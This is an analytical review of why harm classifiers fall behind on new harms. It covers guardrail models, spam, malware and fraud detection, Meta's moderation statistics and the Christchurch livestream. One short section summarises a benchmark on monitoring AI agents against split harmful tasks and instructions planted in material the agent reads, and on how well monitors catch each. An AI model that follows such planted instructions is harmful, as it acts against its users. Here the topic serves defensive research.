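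Some of the drop in performance on unfamiliar categories depends on how developers use the labels. QwenGuard, an image guardrail trained to imitate model answers, scored 0.846 on the benchmark that came with its training data, 0.436 on a second benchmark, and an average of 0.328 over the five policies. Piao and colleagues trained another model on the same data with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right verdict in its own way. That model scored 0.718, 0.624 and 0.456 on the same three tests. Both models used the same labels, so the number of labels can't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-VL without guardrail training scored 0.487 on the five policies, higher than either guardrail.

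Xu and colleagues found an even steeper drop in LLaVAGuard, a related image guardrail. Its accuracy was 92% on a set of sexual images but zero on a set about self-harm and another about weapons. GPT-4o scored 72% and 83% on those two sets. Weapons were probably not new to LLaVAGuard, although Xu and colleagues describe the categories as unseen. QwenGuard, which was trained on the same data, cited a rule against promoting weapons when it flagged a museum photograph of a revolver. The zeros may therefore reflect unfamiliar images or instructions more than an unfamiliar harm.

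Li and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested whether text guardrails follow the policy they are given. They took unsafe examples and deleted every rule that each example broke, leaving the rest of the policy in place, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, gave that verdict 64% of the time, and a version that reasons in writing gave it 82% of the time. DynaGuard, which its developers trained specifically to follow written policies, gave it only 36% of the time.

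A lenient model would do well on this test by calling most things safe, which may have helped Qwen3-4B, whose F1 with the full policy was only 0.269. Leniency doesn't explain the gap between DynaGuard and the reasoning version, because their F1 scores with the full policy were almost the same (0.566 and 0.551). Shuffling the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

DynaGuard made some use of the policy. When Li and colleagues deleted all the rules, F1 fell below 0.06 for all three models. DynaGuard seems to have looked for harm when it was given a policy, but then relied heavily on what it had already learned to treat as harmful. A guardrail like that would probably do well on a new category that resembles familiar harms, and badly on one that covers something most people consider harmless. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment removed rules, while a company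 with a new category adds one.

Specialized training doesn't always make a guardrail worse at following new rules. The models that Sreedhar and colleagues trained got better at following custom policies.

### When no content category fits

Sometimes the content of a conversation isn't enough to tell whether harm has occurred. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) studied AI agents, which can send emails and use other software. In some cases, a user splits a harmful task into parts that look innocent, and in others, an outsider plants an instruction in material the agent reads. The guardrail models in the study had no category for planted instructions.

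The researchers also prompted general language models to act as monitors, without training them on labeled examples. When they asked a monitor to judge the intent of the tasks in the conversation, its AUC was 0.960 for split tasks but 0.521 for planted instructions, which is close to guessing. When they asked it to judge what the agent was doing, its AUC was 0.952 for split tasks and 0.985 for planted instructions.

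The benchmark's design partly explains the low score. Its harmless examples also contain planted instructions, but the agent refuses to follow them, so a monitor that looks only for suspicious text has little basis for telling harmless examples from harmful ones. Still, a better description of the harm raised the monitor's score from 0.521 to 0.985 without new labels.

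## Spam, phishing and malware detection over two decades

Few harms have a longer labeled history than spam and malware. Researchers were training spam filters by 1998 and malware detectors by 2001, and users and antivirus companies have supplied new examples ever since. Classifiers in these fields still fall behind repeatedly, because spammers and malware authors keep producing new variants of the same harms. Scarce labels are therefore probably not the only reason classifiers lag on new harms, though a long labeled history does seem to make the lag easier to repair each time.

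### Why spam filters rarely run short of labels

Spam filters get many of their labels from the people who receive spam. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) describes SpamCop, a service that many people used both to filter their mail and to send complaints about spam. Each complaint can also serve as a label. Filtering companies such as Brightmail collected more examples with spam traps, which are email addresses they created and advertised only to attract spam. Nearly everything that arrives at these addresses is spam.

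A spam trap avoids the cold start problem because it collects examples without a classifier to guide the search. It works because spammers write to any address they can find. Examples of many other harms can't be collected this way. A harasser usually has a particular victim in mind and would ignore a decoy. Spam researchers found harmless email harder to get than spam, because people wanted to keep their own mail private.

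Spam is also common. Fawcett combined an archive of spam from 2002 with his own saved mail and estimated that spam made up 67% to 99% of the total, depending on the week. For another user, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. Even at 32%, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 98%, so spam filters mostly avoid the high proportion of false alarms that a low base rate causes.

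The share of email that is spam changes, which makes filters hard to compare. Fawcett warned that a filter that outperforms another on a test set with 80% spam may do worse than the other on a set with 40%. Users also mind losing a real message far more than receiving an unwanted one. Brightmail's chief technology officer argued that filtering out even a small amount of real mail defeats the purpose, because users then have to check the spam folder themselves. A company that sets a high threshold for blocking mail for this reason will let through some new spam that its filter already scores fairly high.

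To show how quickly spam changes, Fawcett counted the words in each week's spam for 2002 and looked for sudden bursts. Words such as "free" and "click" recurred throughout the year. The words "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" burst in week 18, during a wave of messages asking for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. Before then, such words had not been strong signs of spam. In April 2003, spammers began advertising playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted officials. The campaign soon faded, and few of its distinctive words remained useful for detection.

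For those campaigns, a few hundred labels from the past week were probably more useful than many more from the past year. But Fawcett measured changes in vocabulary, not how much recall a filter lost because of them. Most other researchers didn't measure that loss either. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review of the field, reports that most earlier evaluations didn't try to deal with drift, and that developers find it hard to tell real drift from noise.

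### Malware tests in time order

Malware researchers have measured the loss directly. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) noted that published F1 scores for Android malware detection had reached 0.99, leaving almost no room for improvement. They suspected that the usual test, cross-validation, was too easy. In cross-validation, researchers shuffle all their apps and divide them into, say, ten parts. They train a classifier on nine parts, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

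If the data is shuffled before it is split into training and test sets, a classifier may be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the shuffled training set will probably include at least one member of every family in the test set. In real use, some of the malware a detector has to classify will come from families that didn't exist when it was trained.

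Pendlebury and colleagues retested two well-known malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. With shuffled data, Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. A third detector, which used deep learning, scored 0.64 on the later apps.

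Most of the loss came from missed malware. Averaged over the 24 test months, Drebin had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.48. MaMaDroid had about the same precision, but its recall was only 0.20.

An unrealistically high share of malware in the test data can hide this decay. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with shuffled data and 0.96 in time order. But a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test, so neither score is much evidence of how well the detector works.

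The team then measured how much new labels would help. Each month they added some of that month's apps to the training data and retrained the detectors. When they labeled only a portion, they chose the apps the detector was least certain about.

| Share of new apps labeled each month | Labels over two years | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
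| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

With the first 709 new labels, Drebin achieved more than half of the improvement it could gain from labeling everything. Those labels enlarged the original training set of roughly 58,000 apps by little more than 1%. That is too few to explain such a large improvement, which likely came from the new labels being recent and well chosen. Labeling 709 files by hand would take an average company about nine days, based on an earlier estimate of 80 files a day that Pendlebury and colleagues cite.

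Even when every app was labeled each month, Drebin's score stayed well below the 0.91 from the shuffled test. Each new month presumably brought some malware unlike any from earlier months, which past labels don't cover. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that retrained detectors may still perform unevenly over time.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the test to more than a decade in *LAMDA*, using over a million Android apps. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never retrained them. The detector that did best on apps from the training years missed 1.7% of the malware from those years, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged, fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

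The malware classifier's F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.47, but F1 overstates the decay in some years. Haque and colleagues report sharp drops from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, and they had trouble finding enough malware for 2017 and 2024. A smaller share of malware would have lowered F1 even if the miss rates had stayed the same.

The decline was also uneven. Scores partly recovered between 2019 and 2022, when apps seem to have resembled those from the training years more than apps from 2017 and 2018 did. If time were the cause, a detector trained in 2014 should have done worse in 2020 than in 2018.

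### New families and altered old ones

*FARM* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of malware drift. Entirely new families appear, and malware writers change the programs in existing families. Only the first kind resembles a new harm category with no labels, because existing families may already have thousands of them.

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a standard decision-tree classifier on Windows files that had appeared by September 2019, then tested it on files from each of the next 12 months without retraining. The classifier examines a file without running it, using features such as its size and byte patterns.

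They compared it with a behavior-based system. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, read records of what the malicious training files did when run in an isolated environment, and wrote rules for detecting similar behavior. The team discarded rules that were faulty or that matched any harmless training file, leaving 8,648 of 13,998. When a file matched only a few groups of similar rules, Gemini classified the file directly. The table gives the share of malware that each system missed in five of the 12 months.

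| Month | Malware from new families | Decision tree, known families | Decision tree, new families | Behavior rules, known families | Behavior rules, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 50.3% | 5.4% | 24.1% |
| January 2020 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 34.4% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| April 2020 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| July 2020 | 23.2% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
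| September 2020 | 15.1% | 15.3% | 27.0% | 3.4% | 16.8% |

The October figures are one of the clearest examples of classifiers lagging on new harms. The decision tree missed half the malware from new families but less than 4% of other malware, even though people have labeled malware for decades.

In July, however, the decision tree missed a smaller share of malware from new families than from known ones. By September it was missing 15% of the malware from families it had trained on. Because those families were still far more common, they accounted for about three-quarters of all the malware it missed, which a company watching only for new families would have overlooked.

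The behavior rules missed less malware from new families in 11 of the 12 months, although both systems started from the same labeled files. Saul and colleagues explain that new malware often does some of the same things as old malware, even when the files look different. For instance, the rules caught a file from a family that first appeared in January 2020 because the file behaved like three older families. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, the distance between old and new malware is smaller when a classifier examines behavior.

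Behavior records can't be the whole reason the rules held steady, because the performance of ordinary classifiers that Saul and colleagues trained on the same records declined in the last six months. Gemini's general knowledge of software probably made the difference. That raises the concern that Gemini's training data, which runs to January 2025, already included information about malware from 2019 and 2020.

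To check for memorization, the team had a closely related Gemini model write rules from 4,307 malicious files first seen in 2026, then tested the rules on 589 others. The rules caught 93.9%, nearly the same as the 94.2% for the older malware. This is good evidence against memorization but weaker evidence about how well the rules catch new malware families, because the team doesn't say it kept the families in the test separate from those used to write the rules.

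A majority vote among the decision tree, the rules and Gemini's own verdicts gave the best results, catching 96.4% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.03%. A decision tree that the team retrained each month with 1% of the new files caught 95.8% with a false positive rate of 0.08%. So a system that examined more of the evidence did as well as one that received new labels every month.

A newer collection of files gives a milder result. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. Its AUPRC was 0.997 on the full test set and 0.899 on a second test set, whose malware came from 75 families missing from the training data. Malware made up half of the full set but less than 1% of the second, and a lower share of malware reduces AUPRC, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the families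 being new.

The same detector had an AUPRC of only 0.572 on 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had recognized when they first appeared. Malware was about twice as common in this test as in the one for new families, so the share of malware can't explain the lower score. Recency can't explain it by itself either, because Joyce and colleagues collected these files over all 64 weeks, including the year that the training data covers. They chose the files because other detectors had missed them, and their own detector tended to miss them too. A well-disguised file can be much harder to detect than an undisguised file from a new family.

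Results for new families also vary widely. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes tests on 16 families of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The system's recall was about 88% in an ordinary test. On families excluded from its training data, recall averaged 44% and ranged from 28% for WannaCry to 64% for Qilin. WannaCry, the harder of the two to detect, spread around the world in 2017, years before Qilin appeared. The excluded families were new only to the classifier, so the test is similar to removing a topic from a guardrail model's training data.

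*VOLTRON* (2025) reports a much higher figure. Its Android detector caught 95.2% of malware from new families, with a false positive rate of 2.7%, but it caught none from seven of the 54 families in the test. Both results are possible if those seven families contributed few files. A company could therefore publish an excellent average for new malware and still have no protection against a particular new family.

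In the same comparison, MaMaDroid caught 89.1%, but its recall averaged 20% over two years in Pendlebury and colleagues' time-ordered test. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests differed in their apps, training data and the time they covered. A single detection rate for "new" malware means little unless the reader knows how the researchers built the test.

Detecting that a program is malware is easier than recognizing that it belongs to a new family. In *AndroTruth* (2025), one classifier tended to sort malware from new families into a few known ones. Guardrail models make a similar mistake when they flag a new harm under the wrong rule.

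### Labels that arrive after the harm

Retraining helps only once somebody knows the right labels, and for many harms that takes time. A bank has to approve or reject a card payment almost immediately, but it may not learn that the payment was fraudulent until the customer complains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay in a real detection system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days.

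During that time the bank's classifier learns from out-of-date labels. If criminals invent a new kind of fraud on Monday, most examples of it may not be labeled correctly until the following week. But more than 90% of the accounts in the study had at least one further payment within a day, and a bank can use those later payments to recheck an account before the customer notices anything.

*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a method by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues that learns from two streams of fraud labels. Investigators check a small number of alerts and return those labels quickly. Labels for all other payments arrive days later, and only if customers report the fraud.

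The fast stream contains only payments that the classifier already flags as suspicious. A new kind of fraud that gets low scores will therefore show up mainly in the slow stream, so the labels that would help the classifier most take the longest to arrive. Some labels never arrive, because many customers rarely check their statements. A fraudulent payment that nobody reports goes into the training data as a genuine one, which trains the classifier to treat that kind of fraud as harmless.

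Malware labels can take even longer. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that researchers wait anywhere from ten days to more than two years before using antivirus verdicts as labels. Using the first verdicts is risky, since the 6,315 files that every antivirus product missed would all have been labeled harmless on the day they appeared. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting the verdicts they used as final labels.

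Waiting to label files makes the labels more accurate, but it can also make a test unrealistic. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) points out that researchers commonly train detectors on labels that only became available long after the files appeared. A company would not have had those labels at the time, so the measured performance is too high. The paper proposes that both the training files and their labels should come from before the test period.

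This probably affects the retraining results in *TESSERACT* too. Pendlebury and colleagues used apps old enough for the antivirus verdicts to have settled, which takes about a year, so their 709 labels were as accurate as hindsight could make them. A company could match those results only if its analysts judged new files correctly within the month. Otherwise, its gains from retraining would be smaller or come later.

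Delayed labels also interfere with systems that detect drift and update the classifier in response. In a simulation with Android apps, *Machine Learning (In) Security* found that such a system improved detection a lot when labels arrived immediately. It recommends that developers design these systems to account for the delay or find ways to get real labels sooner.

Phishing leaves defenders the least time to respond. In a phishing campaign, criminals send people to a fake website, often a copy of a bank's, to steal their passwords. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured victims' visits to phishing pages over a year to find gaps in existing defenses. Infosec Institute's summary of that work, *Phishing attack timeline*, counts more than 4.8 million victims and calls the first 21 hours of a campaign the most critical.

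If phishing labels took a week to arrive, as in card fraud, they would be useless against the campaign they describe. They could still help against the next one if the criminals reused enough of the same material. A phishing classifier with years of labels can therefore still be too late for each campaign.

Oest and colleagues found that a small number of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of victims, so recall counted by campaign could be misleading. A classifier might catch 95 of 100 campaigns and still fail to protect most victims if the five it missed included the largest.

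### Which lessons apply to rarer harms

The low-effort fixes in these fields depend on having many cases. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, according to Saul and colleagues. Earlier work on the same Windows files found that labeling a random 1% of each month's files worked about as well as more complex selection methods. For harmful text, however, OpenAI found that active learning worked much better than random selection.

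The difference probably comes from how common the harm is. In Pendlebury and colleagues' data, 709 apps chosen at random would include about 70 malicious ones. At the 0.03% rate that OpenAI found for hateful threats, 709 random items would include no threats about four times out of five. At about 30 labels a month, random selection would take more than nine years on average to find a single threat.

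Malware also has a fairly clear definition, although the tests make it look clearer than it is. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew from. Harassment researchers can't drop unclear cases as easily, because annotators' disagreements over pandemic tweets suggest that too little would be left.

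A long labeled history can be very uneven, and this seems to apply widely. The malware in *EMBER2024* belongs to 6,787 families. Twelve account for a third of the malicious files, while almost half have five files or fewer. When Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier to name the family, its F1 was 0.67 if each file counted equally and 0.44 if each family did. They attribute the lower score mainly to a lack of training data for small families. Similarly, a platform may have ten years of labels for harassment but only a handful for one form of it.

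The shuffled test would mislead in other fields too. Researchers usually test guardrail models on a random split of a public dataset, so the training data contains examples very similar to the test examples. *EXE-Bench* (2026), which ranks Windows malware detectors, concludes that a test score alone doesn't predict how stable a detector will be over time. A guardrail's score on a random split probably doesn't predict how it will handle next year's requests either.

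Feedback is the hardest advantage to reproduce. People who receive spam have a reason to report it, and people who lose money to fraud eventually notice. When a chatbot helps someone plan a crime, the only person in the conversation is the one who asked for help, and that person has a strong reason not to report it.

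## Platform enforcement figures and the Christchurch livestream

Social media companies get more help from the public than chatbot developers do, because people who see a hateful post can report it. Facebook uses those reports as a benchmark for its software. At the end of 2017, users reported most of the hate speech that Facebook removed before its software found it. Three years later, the software found nearly all of the removed hate speech first. This figure is narrower than recall because it leaves out hate speech that Facebook never removed, though the rise would be consistent with a classifier improving as labels accumulate.

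### Three years of rising proactive rates

Of the hate speech Facebook acted on in the last quarter of 2017, it found 23.6% before users reported it, according to Kantor's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*. This share is called the proactive rate. The later figures below come from Facebook (2021), Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, and AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*.

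| Quarter | Hate speech | Bullying and harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 23.6% | – |
| Q4 2019 | 80.5% | – |
| Q1 2020 | 88.8% | 16% |
| Q2 2020 | 95% | – |
| Q3 2020 | 94% | 26% |
| Q4 2020 | 97% | 49% |

The rate can rise because a platform's systems find more violating posts, or because the platform acts on fewer of the posts that users report. The rate for bullying rose because detection improved. Facebook acted on 3.5 million pieces of bullying content in the third quarter of 2020 and 6.3 million in the fourth. At the published rates, its systems found about 0.9 million of them before users reported them in the third quarter and 3.1 million in the fourth. The number it acted on after a user report also rose, from about 2.6 million to 3.2 million.

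The hate speech figures are less clear. The total Facebook acted on rose from 22.1 million to 26.9 million, but the number it acted on after a report fell from about 1.3 million to 0.8 million. Its software may have reached those posts before anyone could report them. But Rosen says the pandemic had left the company short of reviewers, who were concentrating on the most harmful content. They may therefore have worked through fewer reports.

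Some gains came too fast for a slow build-up of labels to explain. On Instagram, the proactive rate for hate speech rose from 44.5% to 84.2% in one quarter of 2020, while posts acted on rose from about 808,000 to 3.3 million. AdExchanger reports that the company credited progress in automated detection. Instagram could draw on Facebook's years of labeling hate speech, which may be why it caught up so quickly.

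New harms are also hard to see in the totals. Facebook widened its definition of hate speech over these years, and Kantor mentions new rules against Holocaust denial, blackface and some stereotypes about Jewish people. All of these count toward the same overall rate. If Holocaust denial made up 1% of removals and users had reported every instance first, the rate would have been at most one percentage point lower. A classifier could therefore fail completely on a newly banned kind of hate speech while the published figure kept rising.

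### What the proactive rate leaves out

The calculation includes only content that Facebook acted on. Suppose a platform has a million hateful posts and removes 100,000 of them, 97,000 before any user report. Its proactive rate is 97%, although 90% of the hateful posts are still online. Facebook's chief technology officer nevertheless presented the rise in Facebook's rate from 24% to 97% as unusually fast improvement for technology used on that scale.

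In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave a large collection of the company's internal documents to US regulators and the press. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that, according to these documents, some of the company's engineers doubted AI could adequately moderate harmful content.

Facebook's preferred measure of success was prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. To estimate it, the company has reviewers label a sample of content that people have seen. Because the sample doesn't depend on what the classifiers flagged, it can reveal harm that they missed. Kantor puts the prevalence of hate speech at 0.10–0.11% for the third quarter of 2020. It fell to 0.07–0.08% in the next quarter.

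Prevalence doesn't measure recall either, because a platform can lower prevalence by showing hateful posts to fewer people without removing more of them. Rosen mainly credits changes to the News Feed for the late 2020 drop. Classifiers probably contributed, since the feed ranks posts partly by how likely they are to break a rule.

The proactive rate also depends on how often users report content. In the EU, reports of hate speech on Facebook fell by about 19% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of bullying by about 30%, according to Social Media Today, which suggests that people may be using Facebook less. If fewer reports lead to fewer removals, the proactive rate rises even when the classifiers find no more than before.

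### Why bullying trailed hate speech

Bullying is an old harm, and Facebook had plenty of examples, having acted on 6.3 million in one quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says bullying is harder for software to detect because it is "highly personal by nature". The rules also depend on the target. Meta allows harsher criticism of public figures than of private individuals, so a sentence that is acceptable about a senator can be forbidden about a classmate.

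A classifier given only the sentence can't tell the two apart, however many labeled examples it is trained on, so its learning curve levels off at a high error rate. To lower that rate, a company has to give the classifier more information about each case.

The gains of 2020 fit this account. Facebook says it changed its systems to read a comment together with the post it replies to, because "This is great news" means something different under a birth announcement than under news of a death. The proactive rate for bullying tripled that year. Facebook also credits better training data and models, so context may explain only part of the improvement.

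Meta's prevalence figure for bullying covers only cases that a reviewer can judge without a deeper understanding of the context. It therefore leaves out the cases that are probably hardest for classifiers, and neither published measure shows how much of that bullying stays online.

### Fewer automatic removals since 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to focus its proactive enforcement on illegal and severe violations and to rely more on user reports for the rest. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and that it had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March.

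Proactive rates then fell across a range of policy areas, partly because of these changes. Social Media Today reports a 7% reduction in proactive detection of hateful conduct, Meta's newer name for hate speech. The higher thresholds alone could explain this, even if the classifiers recognized it as well as before, so a falling proactive rate is as hard to interpret as a rising one.

Prevalence barely changed for most harms. For bullying on Facebook it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and for violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that such small increases may mask a much larger rise, because a system that filters less also detects less. This seems wrong for most categories because Meta estimates prevalence from a sample of views rather than from what its systems flag. The argument is stronger for bullying, because the sample leaves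 out cases that depend on context.

An outside count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate points to a much larger increase in abusive Facebook comments to US lawmakers. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) names the Center as the source of the research, and Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the results. After the policy change, hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying comments rose from 15,700 to 39,900. Comments to politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, so a sharp rise there could leave overall prevalence almost unchanged. The counts would also rise if lawmakers received more comments overall.

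The latest edition of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, which covers the first half of 2026, puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, averaged over all categories. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity, one of the platform's most heavily policed categories, fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to large language models closing gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events.

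Meta publishes much less data on newer harms. One recent and growing problem is "nudify" apps, which use AI to create fake nude images of real people. Meta removed more than 344,000 ads for them between November 2025 and January 2026, but didn't say what percentage it removed before anyone complained. For scam ads, a much older problem, it reported removing 159 million in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. Without that percentage for nudify ads, or an estimate of how many stayed up, the removal count can't show whether detection lagged.

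### Removals and appeals in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish more detail. The table uses figures from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which cover ordinary posts and comments in the EU from January to June 2025.

| Category | Removals | Removed automatically | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 27% |
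| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 55% |
| Dangerous individuals and organizations | 511,211 | 71% | 41% |
| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 54% | 54% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 16% |

All of these harms are old, yet the share removed automatically ranges from 11% to 99%. The share tends to be lower in categories where meaning depends on context. Bullying had nearly half as many removals as nudity, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain the gap.

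These shares also limit how high the recall of automatic removal could be. People made the decision in about 85% of bullying removals. If their decisions were about as accurate as the automatic ones, automation removed at most about 15% of the bullying on Facebook, and less if some was never removed. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 49% for hateful conduct and 94% for nudity. Recall for detection could be higher, because software may have found many of the other posts and passed them to a reviewer.

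Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, develop this kind of reasoning formally in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. They point out that user reports are a poor way to estimate how much harm a platform missed, because the people who report aren't typical. But each report the platform confirms is one definite miss, so the total gives a minimum. In the same six months, Facebook removed 190,252 posts and comments that it had initially left up, after the people who reported them asked for a second review. That is a very loose minimum, and Meta doesn't split it by category.

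The number of successful appeals gives a minimum for wrongful removals if both come from the same set of decisions. Meta's tables don't meet that condition, because some appeals concern removals from earlier periods. The tables also combine automatic removals with human ones. The high success rate of nudity appeals may mean that the classifier makes many mistakes, or that mistakes about nudity are easy to recognize on a second look.

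Meta publishes one error figure for automation alone, the share of automatic actions that it later reversed. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For posts and comments on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Smaller languages, which presumably have fewer labels, did not consistently have higher rates. The rate was 23.1% in Italian and 20.6% in Spanish, compared with 6.4% in Estonian and 6.3% in Irish. The pattern could reflect who appeals as much as how well the classifiers work.

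### The first reported recall figures

Platforms had to publish their first reports in a common EU format by late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The format covers the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the figures for the second half of 2025.

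| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.520 |
| Instagram | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.730 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 |

By Facebook's own account, its automated detection had a recall of 0.52, meaning it missed nearly half of harmful posts. Its accuracy still rounds to 100% because almost everything people post is harmless.

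Comparing platforms is risky. YouTube probably calculated recall in a nonstandard way, because its figure, taken literally, would mean that its systems missed 99.85% of violating user content. Agarwal and colleagues note that the EU rules don't define how a platform should measure accuracy. A platform can use a random sample, the record of complaints or only a description in words, as long as it discloses the method.

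The rules require these figures by language but not by harm category, so the reports don't show whether Facebook's misses were mostly bullying, hate speech or a type of content it had recently banned. A breakdown by category might not help much with new harms, because they have too few removals to estimate precision reliably.

### The Christchurch livestream

On March 15, 2019, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook's software didn't flag the video, and the company said publicly that its classifier had failed because it had too few examples to learn from.

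According to Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, the broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. None of those viewers reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and somebody had posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan.

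Facebook's reporting system also had a gap. It prioritized reports about live videos, but once a broadcast had ended, it prioritized only reports that gave suicide as the reason. The people who reported the Christchurch video gave other reasons, so their reports went through the ordinary process.

Rosen wrote that a system needs "many thousands of examples" to learn to detect a kind of content. This approach had worked for nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence, but livestreamed attacks were rare. He also warned that footage from a shooting game can look like a real attack, so if the software flagged thousands of gaming streams, reviewers might miss an actual attack.

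Facebook could look for copies of the video with matching technology, which compares new uploads with material it has already identified and so needs only one example. In the first 24 hours, the company blocked 1.2 million copies at upload and removed another 300,000 after they had appeared. People had edited the video, filmed it off their screens and recorded it from television, producing more than 800 visually distinct versions. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which caught some versions whose images had changed too much for visual matching.

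By its own count, Facebook stopped 80% of the removed copies before anyone could see them, but it had missed the original. A rate calculated over individual items would mostly reflect the copies. The first case of a new kind of harm matters more, but it barely affects that rate.

### Retraining on substitute footage

Facebook's graphic violence classifier gave the broadcast a relatively low score, according to Gizmodo's report on an internal document from June 2019 that Haugen later released. This complicates the explanation that examples were scarce, because Rosen said Facebook had plenty for graphic violence. The company had long been labeling graphic violence in general, but had almost no examples that looked like this video, which was filmed from the attacker's point of view.

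Timing was a second weakness. According to the document, Facebook's systems could detect violence only after a broadcast had run for five minutes, and the attacker started filming as the violence began.

Because real examples were so rare, Facebook instead collected body-camera footage from police, videos from the military, and recordings of recreational shooting and simulations. It used these to build a detector for first-person shooting and improve an existing tool called XrayOC. According to the document, the time needed to flag a livestreamed shooting fell from five minutes to about 12 seconds.

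Facebook therefore seems to have closed much of the gap without a large set of real attack videos. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, the substitute footage reduced the distance between the training data and the harm. This supports Rosen's claim that suitable examples were missing, but suggests that they didn't have to show the harm itself. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the footage and how much from changes to the tool.

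The 12-second detection time is also weak evidence about the next attack. Facebook chose the substitutes because they resembled the Christchurch video, so success on that video, or on footage much like it, was close to guaranteed. Even if the test had been fair, it would have included only one case. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one success out of one is consistent at 95% confidence with a miss rate of up to 95%. The detection time also doesn't measure how often the new detector mistook a video game for an attack, which Rosen had called a challenge in its own right.

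Later results were mixed at best. Gizmodo lists two shootings broadcast on Facebook Live that Facebook's systems failed to flag: the 2020 killing of David Dorn, a retired police chief, and a man's shooting of his girlfriend. In August 2021 a man livestreamed a bomb threat for hours. These broadcasts may have looked different from an attack filmed by the gunman, so a first-person detector might not have helped much. The miss rate can't be calculated from these three misses because nobody published how many broadcasts the detector caught.

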